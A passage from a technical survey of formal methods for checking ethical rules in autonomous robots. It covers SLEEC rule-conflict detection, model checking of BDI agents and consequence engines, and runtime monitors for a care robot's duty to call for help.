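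Checking rules in pairs can also understate a conflict, as three rules adapted from an example in the language-model work by Feng and colleagues show. After a fall, the robot must make a call within five minutes. After a call, it must unlock the front door within five minutes. After a fall, it must not unlock the door for ten minutes. A pairwise check finds that the two door rules can conflict if the robot makes a call after a fall. Only checking all three rules together shows that every fall leads to this conflict, because the first rule requires the call.

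Checking the rules in pairs keeps each search small. A set of 39 rules has 741 pairs, and the tool can skip any that share no event. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect most systems to have tens of rules rather than hundreds.

### Searching for a trace that obeys every rule

LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that Feng and colleagues built, analyses the whole set at once. It first turns each "unless" clause into an ordinary condition, so R3 becomes one rule for users who assent and another for users who don't. It then translates the rules into a form of first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects of a kind or about the existence of one. Each occurrence of an event is an object with a time, and each reading of the measures is an object with a time and a set of values. R2 becomes the following formula, with times in minutes:

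∀ alarm ∃ call (alarm.time ≤ call.time ≤ alarm.time + 2)

This means that a call follows every smoke alarm within two minutes. To look for a fault, the tool adds a statement to the rules and uses a solver to check whether any trace satisfies the combined formula.

| Fault | Formula that the solver receives | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | All the rules, and "something triggers this rule" | No trace satisfies it |
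| Redundancy | All the other rules, and "something violates this rule" | No trace satisfies it |
| Over-restrictiveness | All the rules, and "the desired behaviour occurs" | No trace satisfies it |
| Insufficiency | All the rules, and "the unwanted behaviour occurs" | Some trace satisfies it |

If a trace exists, the solver returns it as an example. Otherwise, it returns a proof that none exists, and the tool works back through the proof to highlight the clauses that caused the problem.

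Situational conflicts are harder to find because the tool has to show that every continuation of some history breaks a rule, which a solver that looks for a single trace cannot do directly. LEGOS-SLEEC instead searches for a simpler pattern, in which something triggers a rule while a response already in force blocks what that rule requires. Every match is a real conflict, but the search misses conflicts that do not fit the pattern, which Feng and colleagues call transitive situational conflicts and leave to future work.

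In a case modelled on their example, a robot must call support within five minutes of a user's fall, but not during the first four, so that the user has time to get up. At bedtime it must switch to quiet mode within three minutes, and quiet mode forbids calls for six minutes. If the user falls exactly at bedtime, the robot must break a rule, because the ban covers the fifth minute no matter when it switches. The tool does not report a conflict at the moment of the fall, because no response in force at that point blocks the call for the full five minutes. It can report one when quiet mode begins later, but a reader could mistake that for a problem the robot can avoid with better timing.

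Both methods also miss conflicts that depend on what event names mean, such as the one between muting notifications and sending a warning, unless someone supplies that information.

### How long the ban on calling can last

The conflict between R2 and R3 depends on three numbers. Suppose R3 forbids calls for p minutes after a fall, and an alarm that sounds a minutes after the fall requires a call within d minutes. The ban lasts from minute 0 to minute p, and the call must come between minute a and minute a + d. The robot cannot obey both rules if the ban covers this entire window, which happens when

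a + d ≤ p

For R3 and R2, p = 4 and d = 2, so the conflict arises for any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The condition then becomes a + 2 ≤ 1, which no alarm after the fall can meet. Any ban shorter than two minutes would also remove the conflict.

This solution works only if the robot's software issues HumanOnFloor once per fall, because repeated one-minute bans would form a longer ban and bring the conflict back. Adding an exception for smoke alarms to R3 would not solve the original problem, because R3 reads its measures at the moment of the fall, before the alarm has sounded.

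The alarm can also come first. Suppose the user falls and declines help f minutes after the alarm, before the robot has called. The ban then lasts until minute f + p, but the call is due by minute d, so the robot cannot obey both rules if f + p ≥ d. With a one-minute ban, this happens if the user falls between one and two minutes after the alarm.

Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the shorter ban therefore leaves a situational conflict between R2 and the revised R3. This conflict is less serious than the original one because the robot can avoid it by calling within a minute of the alarm, whereas it cannot avoid a fall just before an alarm.

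The checkers do not distinguish conflicts that are unavoidable from those the system could avoid by acting sooner. Getir Yaman and colleagues report a conflict for a drone that must fly home within a minute of a battery warning but must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. In the counterexample, the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the warning, so the drone had time to leave before the alarm. People reading such a report must decide whether to change the rules or require the system to act sooner.

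### The user who cannot answer

Comparing rules in pairs cannot reveal that R3 leaves an unconscious user without help, because no two rules conflict there. LEGOS-SLEEC can find this gap if someone writes down what the robot is supposed to achieve:

```
exists HumanOnFloor and (not userResponsive)
while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

The tool searches for a trace that obeys the rules and in which an unresponsive person is on the floor and the robot calls within four minutes. It must also be given the fact that an unresponsive person cannot assent. Otherwise, it can construct a trace in which the user is unresponsive but humanAssents is true, and it will find no fault. The language-model work by Feng and colleagues provides a way to state that one measure implies another. Once the tool has the fact about assent, R3 blocks the call in every such case, no trace satisfies the formula,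 and the tool reports R3 as over-restrictive.

The deadline in the stated purpose also matters. If the purpose required only that a call eventually happen, a call at minute 5, after R3's ban had ended, would satisfy it, and the tool would report nothing.

Calinescu and colleagues combine the fix for the unresponsive user with the shorter ban in a new rule, R3'. The rule still requires a call within four minutes of a fall. Its exception now applies only if userResponsive is true and humanAssents is false, and it then bans calls for one minute.

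| User after a fall | R3 | R3' |
|---|---|---|
| Assents to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not assent | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The new rule protects the unconscious user, but after one minute it also means the robot may call for help even though the user has declined it. Stakeholders who want a refusal to last longer would need another way to resolve the conflict with the smoke alarm, such as giving R2 priority while the robot runs.

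R3' also depends on userResponsive, which the robot can determine only by questioning the user and waiting for an answer. If the software waits for the answer before issuing HumanOnFloor, the four-minute limit starts later than the fall. If it issues the event immediately, it has to assume an answer. The checks for conflicts and gaps do not reveal this problem because they take the value of userResponsive as given.

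The method's main weakness is that it finds a gap only if someone has described the behaviour they want or fear. Here, someone had to think of an unresponsive user before software could show that the rules failed that user and confirm that the revision helped.

### Results from nine systems

Feng and colleagues applied LEGOS-SLEEC to 233 rules for nine systems, ranging from early designs to a deployed system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. They then met the tool's developers, ran the checks and judged whether each reported fault was real.

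| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Over-restrictive | Insufficient | False alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive-care robot (ALMI) | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Forest-protection drone | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25.3 |
| Car that gives way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 27.7 |
| Body sensor network | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 46.0 |
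| Dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20.3 |
| Factory robot that works beside people | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 25.3 |
| Hospital triage system | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 30.4 |
| Checker for data-processing agreements | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Driver-attentiveness system | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 42.4 |
| Total | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 | |

These figures add up to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. All six false alarms were about insufficiency, and the researchers attribute them to descriptions of unwanted behaviour that were too general. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the teams had already removed them during their manual review.

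That review had missed 20 situational conflicts. Each involved only two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures, so a person reading through the rules is unlikely to try the right combination.

Insufficiency accounted for more than half of the faults and appeared in every system. The number of these faults depends partly on how many unwanted behaviours the teams described, so it does not measure how incomplete the rules were. Judging whether a reported gap was genuine took discussion. One team, for example, had to decide whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that tracked their health.

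About 60% of the repairs added a rule. The team working on the car added 20 rules to its original 19. New rules can conflict with old ones, so a team has to recheck the set after each round of repairs, which is practical when a check takes less than a minute on a laptop.

The study is evidence that the tool finds real faults that careful people miss. It is weaker evidence of how many faults the tool misses, because the researchers did not plant known faults and count how many it detected. The people who judged the results also co-wrote the paper, although they had not developed the tool.

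The 2025 paper *LEGOS-SLEEC* reports a study in which eight stakeholders, including a doctor, a lawyer and an ethicist, wrote 233 rules and used an early version of the tool to find 40 faults in them. The identical number of rules suggests this was largely the same exercise, so it should not count as independent confirmation. The paper does not explain why its fault count is lower. Its main contribution is an account of where people struggled. The early version did not catch typing errors or undefined events, and it listed the value of every measure at every moment, though most of these values were irrelevant to the fault.

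The developers then improved the tool and tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each participant resolved one situational conflict and one case of insufficiency with each version, using different systems. All four resolved both kinds of fault faster with the new version. However, speed varied widely between participants. On the same conflict in the care robot's rules, the doctor was faster with the old version than the engineer and the philosopher were with the new one. The new version also completed rule text automatically, which accounts for part of the time saved. The experiment did not measure the quality of the repairs.

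More recent work tries to improve the input people give the checker. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) represents human values as goals alongside a system's functional goals and derives SLEEC rules from them. Once the functional goals are written down, a team can draw on them for the purposes that an over-restrictiveness check needs. The paper demonstrates the approach on a medical body sensor network, which shows that it is feasible for one system but not that it uncovers more of the gaps that people overlook.

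## Proving that the decision-making component follows the rules

Once a team has repaired its rules, it can check whether a design obeys them. A care robot has software for seeing, moving, speaking and deciding what to do next, and all this software together has far too many possible behaviours to search. Researchers therefore often verify only the part that makes decisions. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends building that part as a symbolic program, such as a BDI agent, so that a tool can check its choices.

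### How a model checker explores a BDI agent

A BDI agent is a program that chooses what to do using data structures called beliefs, desires and intentions. These names don't imply that the program has a mind. Its beliefs are the statements about its surroundings that it stores as true, though they may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing.

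The programmer writes rules, each with a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals and a list of things to do when the condition holds. The agent repeats a cycle in which it turns new information into beliefs, drops goals it has achieved, and selects and runs a rule. If several rules apply, it may simply run the first in the list. Suppose a care robot's agent has these two rules, in this order:

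```
1. if it believes fetching, continue fetching
2. if it believes humanOnFloor and does not believe userResponsive, call support
```

A model checker needs the agent program, an environment that supplies its inputs, and a property to check. Here the property could be:

□((B humanOnFloor ∧ ¬B userResponsive) → callSupport)

B means "the agent believes", and callSupport means that the agent chooses the call in the current cycle. The environment replaces the sensors and the rest of the robot. It can make each of the three beliefs true or false, which gives eight combinations. The checker runs the program on one combination, then returns to the point where the input arrived and tries the next, until it has tried all eight. It stops following a run that reaches a state it has already examined.

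Only two of the eight combinations include an unresponsive person on the floor. If the robot is not fetching anything, rule 2 applies and the agent makes the call. If it is fetching something, rule 1 takes priority and the agent keeps fetching, so the checker returns this case as a counterexample. After the programmer swaps the two rules, the property holds in all eight cases.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues compare this process to exhaustive testing in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. The result does not depend on how people behave or how often the camera is wrong, because the environment may supply any input on the engineer's list. But an incomplete list can hide a flaw. If the engineer leaves out the belief about fetching, for example, the flawed program passes.

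Most model checkers search a separately written model, but Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the tool behind most of the proofs below, can run the agent program itself. It uses a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and try another input. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, and that checking it beforehand avoids slowing the robot down. The paper's example property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, though a robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this without arriving.

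### Choosing the least unethical plan

Sometimes every option available to a robot breaks some ethical principle. In 2016, Dennis and colleagues presented a framework for such cases and implemented it in a BDI agent called ETHAN. According to Dennis and Fisher, ETHAN is designed on the assumption that the robot's normal behaviour is ethical because engineers have already tested or verified it. In exceptional circumstances, a separate planning system proposes new plans and labels each one with the ethical principles it affects. The agent then ranks the plans by the principles they violate, using an ethical policy that depends on the context.

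Suppose a user of the care robot is unresponsive on the floor and the line to emergency support is not working. In this context, the policy ranks harm to a person as the worst violation, followed by damage to property and then loss of privacy. The planner proposes three plans.

| Plan | Principle it violates | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Send a neighbour a picture of the user and ask for help | Privacy | Least unethical |
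| Break a window to attract attention | Protection of property | Second |
| Wait beside the user until the line works again | Protection from harm | Most unethical |

The agent should ask the neighbour. If the planner also found a plan that violated nothing, such as using a second phone line, the agent should choose that plan. Ranking is harder when a plan violates several principles, because the order of principles alone does not determine whether two small violations are worse than one large one. The policy needs another rule for such cases.

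Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis and colleagues had summarised an earlier version of the result in 2015 in two parts. The agent never carries out a plan that it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, and if every plan violates some principle, it carries out the least unethical one. Both parts follow from one property:

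□(run(p) → no available plan q ranks as less unethical than p)

The words "knows" and "available" limit what the proof covers. The agent knows only what is in the labels, so if the planner fails to label the neighbour plan as a breach of privacy, the agent treats the plan as harmless and the proof still holds. The agent also cannot choose a plan that the planner never proposes. These limits are deliberate because Dennis and Fisher consider planning and learning inherently hard to verify. The framework lets a robot use both while keeping the final choice in a component that engineers can check.

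The proof also doesn't show that the policy is right. If someone reversed the order so that privacy came first and protection from harm last, the agent would wait beside the unconscious user, and the same proof would still succeed. In their later work on specifying ethics, Dennis and Fisher therefore separate two kinds of property. Researchers use the first kind to show that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, often by proving that the program always picks the least unethical action. They use the second kind to test whether the theory is right, by deciding what the system should do in specific scenarios and then checking that it does so.

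A scenario in which the robot must ask the neighbour would expose the reversed policy. But such checks work only where people already agree on the right action, so they help little with contested dilemmas.

### The consequence engine

Ranking plans by principle requires someone or something to supply labels. The consequence engine of Winfield and colleagues uses simulated outcomes instead. It intercepts the robot's normal choice of action and scores the predicted outcome of every available action for both the human and the robot. Each receives 0 if safe, 4 after a collision and 10 after falling into a hole.

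The engine then allows the actions that are safe for the robot if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does. Otherwise, it picks the actions that are safest for the human. A robot that normally avoids collisions may therefore bump into someone to stop them from falling into a hole.

In 2015, Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine as a small program that AJPF could check. It considers the actors in order of priority, with humans first. For each actor, it adds up the harm scores of every remaining action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. If A₀ is the set of all available actions, the set that remains after actor i is:

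Aᵢ = the actions a in Aᵢ₋₁ with the lowest value of Σ harm(outcomes of a for actor i)

If several actions remain, the robot picks the one that brings it closest to its goal. The table shows an invented example with three options.

| Action and predicted result | Human's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| The robot carries on, and the human falls into the hole | 10 | 0 |
| The robot blocks the human's path, and they collide | 4 | 4 |
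| The robot swerves into the hole, and the human stops unharmed | 0 | 10 |

The filter checks the outcome for the human first and keeps only the third action, so the robot destroys itself to save the human from a collision. An engine that added the two scores would choose the second action, with a total of 8. The robot that Winfield and colleagues built used a weighted sum, but its weights let serious harm to a human outweigh everything else.

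Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is too simple for many situations. It cannot rank destroying the robot as worse than moving slightly too close to a person, or rate the same outcome differently in different contexts. It also checks only one action ahead, so it may lead the robot into a position where every next action is unethical.

To verify the engine without any particular surroundings, Dennis and colleagues gave it four abstract actions. For each action, the environment could report any combination of four outcomes, in which the human or the robot falls into the hole or has a collision. Each action therefore has 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outcomes, and the four actions together have 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. AJPF explored them all and proved two kinds of statement:

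- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, every other action puts the human or the robot in the hole or involves the human in a collision.

These results show that the engine follows the intended priorities for any set of predictions of this kind, including wrong ones. They do not show that the scores are reasonable in other settings. The scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall determine how many collisions are as bad as one fall. The program adds up the harm to all humans, so three collisions score 12 and count as worse than one fall. With several people nearby, it would let one person fall into the hole to avoid three collisions, which contradicts the first statement. The check could not detect this because it allowed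 at most one human collision per action.

### Why the robot trials and the grid model disagree

Winfield and colleagues had tested their engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One robot ran the engine, and others played humans, who moved towards a hole but turned away if something blocked them. With one human in danger, the robot rescued it every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the other 42% or so, both fell into the hole.

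Dennis and colleagues recreated the two-human case in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and the humans start in a column along one side. The robot can move to any square in one step, and at each step each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target but could not prove that the humans never fall, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human it would have to reach. The researchers therefore checked the weaker property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen. This property held for both humans.

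They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell, and human 2 fell with probability 0.71875.

| | Robot trials | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's movement | Takes time and may arrive too late | Reaches any square in one step |
| Humans' movement | Steady, with small differences in starting time and direction | A 50% chance of a step towards the hole each time |
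| At least one human stays out of the hole | About 58% of runs | Always |
| Both stay out | 9% of runs | About 28% |

The robot in the model does better mainly because it moves so fast. In the trials, whether the robot saved both humans depended on noise, which human moved first and whether the robot had time to reach them.

The difference between the two humans in the grid comes from how the robot chooses between equally good squares. The robot can detect that the humans are in danger only after they move. By then it has always moved to the same far corner, because that is the square nearest its goal that it can safely reach. From there, the hole blocks its way to human 2 whenever both humans are in danger. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally distant safe squares.

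The figure of 0.71875 is exact, but only for the grid. The 58% is an estimate for physical robots with real delays and noise, so it is far more useful for predicting what e-pucks would do in a similar arena. The model is better for finding out why a human falls, since a checker can return the exact sequence of moves. The gap between the two sets of figures also shows that a calculated probability means little unless someone has compared the model with the machine.

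Both the model and the trials are consistent with an engine that chooses correctly, because a robot with time to reach only one of two people will fail to save the other however well it ranks its options.

### Verifying the decision code of a physical robot

The proofs about the consequence engine were about a rewritten program, not the one that ran on the e-pucks. Bremner and colleagues, including all three researchers behind the grid model, concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical code that is mixed into a larger Python program. They therefore wrote BDIPython, a Python library that keeps the ethical decisions in separate rules. A second program translates those rules into a form AJPF can search.

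The researchers tested the approach with two humanoid NAO robots in an arena of 3 m by 2.5 m. One robot played a human, and the other had an extra layer of control that simulated its possible tasks and chose among them. They used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test code, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. They chose the laws because these are well known and simple, but did not recommend them as real ethics.

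If every task suggested by the normal controller would let the human get too close to danger, the layer adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. In one trial, the "human" walked towards a dangerous object. The robot compared five options, found two that kept the human far enough away, and chose the one that was safer for itself. Its predictions of travel time were slightly wrong, so it approached from the side instead of head-on, but it still stopped the human in time.

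The verification covered the choice among tasks. For each pair of tasks, the environment could report that one or the other was better for human safety, or that neither was. It could do the same for obedience and for the robot's safety. Three properties corresponded to the three laws. The first required that the robot never choose a task if another would leave the human in significantly less danger.

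| | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Proved in 43 to 52 seconds for each property | Stopped after a week without a result |
| States searched | 1,192 | 1,708,076, after the researchers added assumptions |
| Time with assumptions | Not needed | 64 to 76 hours for each property |

The search grows so quickly because each new task must be compared with every existing task. Each pair of tasks has three possible results on each of three measures, or 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations. Five tasks form ten pairs, which gives 27¹⁰, or about 200 trillion. The search also compares walking distance and waiting time, which increases these numbers.

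Allowing every input also produces false alarms. Bremner and colleagues tried to prove that the robot always chooses some task. The checker quickly found a counterexample in which task 1 is reported as better than task 2, task 2 as better than task 3, and task 3 as better than task 1. No task is then best, so the robot selects none. The researchers argue informally that distances in a real room cannot form such a circle. They added this as an assumption, which removed the false alarm and made the search small enough to finish.

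The proof still leaves gaps between the model and the robot. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient for the proof because the robot generates three extra ones. In the rescue trial, however, the robot compared those three with the two original tasks, and the proof does not directly cover a choice among five. A mathematical proof that the selection works for any number of tasks would be stronger than extending the search to more tasks.

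The checker also takes each comparison as an input without examining how the robot calculates it. Two tasks count as equally safe for the human if both keep the human more than a chosen distance from danger, which was 1.5 m in most of the trials. Mistyping that distance as 0.15 m would not affect the proof. The researchers acknowledge that such thresholds shape the robot's ethical behaviour, and that a high threshold for danger to the robot could make it more likely to protect itself.

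Finally, AJPF checked a translation of the Python rules rather than the Python program that ran on the robot. This loses the tool's main advantage, its ability to examine the code actually in use. Bremner and colleagues recommend building a checker that works directly on Python. They also defend the time the proofs took because the translator now exists, so other programmers need only write a BDIPython program and list its inputs. Many other verification methods require someone to rewrite each program by hand.

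### Checking a design against SLEEC rules

The BDI proofs above check what an agent chooses but not how long it takes. R1 to R3 all contain deadlines, so checking them requires a model with a clock. Calinescu and colleagues describe how to check SLEEC rules against a design in RoboChart, a language for drawing a robot's software as diagrams. A tool translates the diagrams into tock-CSP, the notation that also represents the rules in the pairwise conflict check. The design and the rules then share a clock, and a model checker can search for a run of the design that breaks a rule.

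The usual definition of conformance is a problem here because it does not distinguish what a robot needs for its task from what it needs to perceive its surroundings. For example, a rule may apply when the temperature passes a limit, but the robot does not need its own thermometer if it can get the reading from the building. The method therefore uses a special definition for measures such as humanAssents, so that a rule does not require the robot to learn their values in a particular way.

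Calinescu and colleagues apply the method to the care robot designed to put its current task ahead of an emergency. The checker returns the trace in which the robot takes three minutes to abandon the fetching task and two more to get the user's agreement and make the call. This behaviour breaks R3' as well as R3.

Neither delay would break the rule by itself. The engineers could make the robot drop the task within two minutes, or keep the three-minute delay and make sure the robot gets an answer and calls within one minute. Both repairs would pass the check, but with the second, the robot would keep fetching pasta while someone lies on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the team must change the design so that abandoning an unimportant task does not delay the response to a fall.

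The result depends on the durations assumed in the model. If the engineers assume that the robot can always drop its task at once, but it actually needs two minutes to put down a pot of boiling water, the design may pass verification and the robot may still call too late. Engineers therefore have to support these durations with measurements on the real robot.

Existing tools can generate code from a verified RoboChart model, which reduces the risk that programmers implement something different from the model. The generated code still relies on other software to detect a fall or recognise a spoken answer. The four minutes start when the robot detects the person, which may be some time after the fall.

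### Teams and obligations

Decisions often involve several machines and people. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) models two disaster-response teams with three drones between them. The model has 11 agents, including human commanders, planning software and the environment. The researchers checked 31 formulas with MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. The formulas can describe what an agent knows. For example, one states that when a drone is taking emergency action, its commander knows that manual control is unavailable.

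MCMAS checked the drone study's model, which has about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, in 9.5 seconds. It can do this because it represents large sets of states by compact formulas instead of visiting each state in turn. The model is also a simplified design written in MCMAS's own language, whereas AJPF executes a program step by step. The difference between this result and the days AJPF took to check 1.7 million states is therefore less dramatic than it looks.

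The drones choose between harmful actions using numbers that an engineer assigns to the consequences. The study's utilitarian principle permits an action only if no other action has a consequence with a higher value, while its do-no-harm principle permits an action only if the value of the consequence is zero or more. In one case, a drone with an almost empty battery must either crash into a full football stadium or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. If both outcomes have negative values, the do-no-harm principle permits neither action, but the drone will still come down.

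The checker can confirm that the model applies these principles to the numbers, but not that the numbers are right. The study suggests basing them on safety regulations and codes of conduct to limit the engineer's bias. That reduces the engineer's freedom, but a code of conduct is unlikely to specify how much worse a crash into a stadium is than a collision with an aircraft. The study also assumes that each action has only one consequence and that the engineer knows every action and consequence in advance. It acknowledges that the same engineer judges whether the model has resolved a dilemma correctly and that a better measure is needed.

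Other researchers check obligations directly instead of deriving them from numerical values. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith classify a system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse its behaviour, with a drone as their case study. Their approach also allows for several agents and changing surroundings. It avoids putting a number on every harm, but someone still has to decide which class each action belongs in.

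### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

A proof about an agent's beliefs doesn't guarantee that a fallen user gets help. The proof still holds if the camera misses the fall, because the agent never forms the belief that would make it call. It also holds if speech recognition mistakes a groan for "I'm fine", or if the robot chooses to call but the network is down.

One objection is that people care about what a robot does to them, not what it believed at the time. Defenders of the method reply that nobody can prove what will happen in a place as unpredictable as a home or a road. Bremner and colleagues say that a proof can still show that the agent's actions "are taken for the right reasons". They add that the lower-level software for movement and control also exists in machines that make no decisions of their own, and engineers have established ways to test it.

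The reply makes a convincing case for dividing the work. If a robot with a verified agent fails to call for help, investigators can concentrate on its sensors, predictions, physical actions and the assumptions behind the proof. A robot's reasons may also matter when people judge whether its designers acted responsibly. But the proof doesn't estimate how often harm will occur. If two care robots ran the same verified agent, the one with the worse camera would leave more fallen people without help.

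Engineers can also check some of a proof's assumptions while the robot runs. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write the assumptions once, and software turns them into both the environment for the model checker and a monitor for the deployed robot. If the surroundings violate an assumption, the monitor can detect that the proof does not cover the current conditions, and the robot can react. The monitor works for assumptions that show up in the robot's own data, such as the order of its distance comparisons, but it cannot reveal a person whom no sensor has detected.

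## Monitoring a running system for violations

A monitor can check the ethical rules themselves as well as the assumptions behind a proof. It reads the robot's events as they happen (online monitoring) or from a recording afterwards (offline monitoring). Either way, it examines one run and needs no model of the robot. It therefore avoids the searches that took days in the proofs by Bremner and colleagues, and it works on machines whose internal design is unknown, such as another company's car. However, an online monitor has to give a verdict before the run has finished.

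### From a formula to a monitor

Temporal logic defines whether an infinite trace satisfies a formula, but a monitor has only the trace so far. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) therefore uses three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | Every continuation of the trace satisfies the formula |
| Violated | No continuation of the trace satisfies the formula |
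| Undecided | Some continuations satisfy the formula and others do not |

Take the rule that the care robot must stay with a fallen user until help arrives, written stay U help. Its negation is that the robot leaves before help arrives or that help never arrives. A program turns the rule into a monitor in six steps:

1. It takes the formula and its negation.
2. It translates each into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows that carry events. These automata read endless traces, and each accepts a trace if some path through its states keeps returning to certain marked states forever.
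3. For every state, it checks whether the automaton could still accept some endless trace from there.
4. It marks the states that pass this check. Each automaton can now read finite traces. The first accepts a trace if some continuation would satisfy the formula, and the second accepts it if some continuation would violate the formula.
5. It rewrites both automata so that each event leads to exactly one state.
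6. It runs the two automata side by side, attaches a verdict to each pair of states, and merges states that behave identically.

If the robot leaves before help arrives, the first automaton has no arrow to follow, so the verdict is "violated". If help arrives while the robot is still there, the second automaton has no arrow to follow, so the verdict is "satisfied". Until either happens, both automata accept the trace and the verdict is "undecided". The finished monitor has three states, one for each verdict. Bauer and colleagues get the same machine for a rule that a program must not start a new thread of work until it has finished setting itself up.

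A monitor built this way gives its verdict as early as the trace allows. In the worst case, its number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, which could make it impractically large. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of common software requirements. In 54 of these monitors, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. The other 43 had a single state and always gave the verdict "undecided". The generator they used is publicly available as *LTL3 Tools*.

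### The call for help, minute by minute

Under R3', the repaired rule about falls, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes if the user assents:

□((humanOnFloor ∧ humanAssents) → ◇≤4 callSupport)

If the monitor receives one reading a minute, it needs six states: one in which no call is due, four that count the minutes left, and one for a violation. A single countdown is enough even if the user falls twice before the robot calls, because a call in time for the first fall is also in time for the second.

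| Minute | Events | State of the monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No call due | Undecided |
| 1 | The user falls and assents to a call | 4 minutes left | Undecided |
| 2 | None | 3 minutes left | Undecided |
| 3 | The robot calls support | No call due | Undecided |
| 30 | The user falls again and assents | 4 minutes left | Undecided |
| 31 to 33 | None | 3, 2 and then 1 minute left | Undecided |
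| 34 | None | Violation | Violated |
| 35 | The robot calls support | Violation | Violated |

At minute 3 the robot has done everything the rule requires so far, but the verdict is still "undecided" because the user could fall again and the robot could fail to call, as happens half an hour later. The verdict on any "always" rule that the system could still break stays undecided, however long the system has complied. A single failure proves a violation, so the call at minute 35 cannot change the verdict, though it may still help the user.

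A log that shows "undecided" for years is of little use to someone judging the robot. The team can instead start a separate monitor for each fall, using only the formula ◇≤4 callSupport. Each monitor reaches a final verdict within four minutes, so the log would record one duty met and one missed. It would also record how often the rule applied, which distinguishes a robot that responded properly to fifty falls from one whose user never fell.

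Real events arrive at irregular times rather than at one-minute intervals. In *Monitoring of real-time properties*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart extended the construction to formulas with clocks. In practice, the monitor also needs its own timer, because if it ran only when a new event arrived, it could miss that a robot has done nothing after a fall.

### Which ethical rules a monitor can decide

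The form of a rule determines which final verdicts a monitor can reach.

| Rule | Can the monitor find a violation? | Can it find final satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| After this fall, call support within four minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Never share medical data without consent | Yes | No |
| Remind the user to eat at some point | No | Yes |
| Stay with the user until help arrives | Yes | Yes |
| Every postponed reminder eventually comes | No | No |

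The last rule is of the kind that produced the 43 useless monitors. An overdue reminder may still come, and even if it does, the robot may postpone another one forever. A model checker can look for a loop, but Bauer and colleagues explain that a monitor cannot, because a log usually records only part of the system's state. Two moments that look identical in the log may differ in ways that matter later, so a robot that has gone round the kitchen twice will not necessarily go round forever.

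Adding a deadline makes the rule decidable but also changes it. The stakeholders should decide how long a reminder may wait, rather than an engineer who picks a convenient number while building the monitor.

A robot can also fail to satisfy some rules without its monitor ever reporting a violation. If a robot runs forever and its monitor never reports that it shared data without consent, it has complied. But the rule "stay until help arrives" fails if the robot waits forever with a user and help never comes, and the monitor never reports this failure.

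Checking some ethical rules requires comparing several runs. Suppose a care home requires its robots to respond equally quickly to equally urgent requests, whoever makes them. One robot responds to a resident in two minutes, and another takes eight minutes to respond to an equally urgent request from a different resident. If the time limit is ten minutes, each run's trace is acceptable by itself, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares the traces. Bauer and colleagues consider specifications that describe which individual runs are admissible, so those specifications cannot express this rule. Computer scientists call a requirement on a set of traces a hyperproperty.

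A program could compare stored traces, but it would need a way to identify equally urgent requests, and a single pair of traces may differ for a reason unrelated to fairness, such as a longer corridor. Showing unfair treatment therefore usually takes many runs and a statistical comparison. If one robot serves both residents, its trace contains both responses, but the program must still match similar requests.

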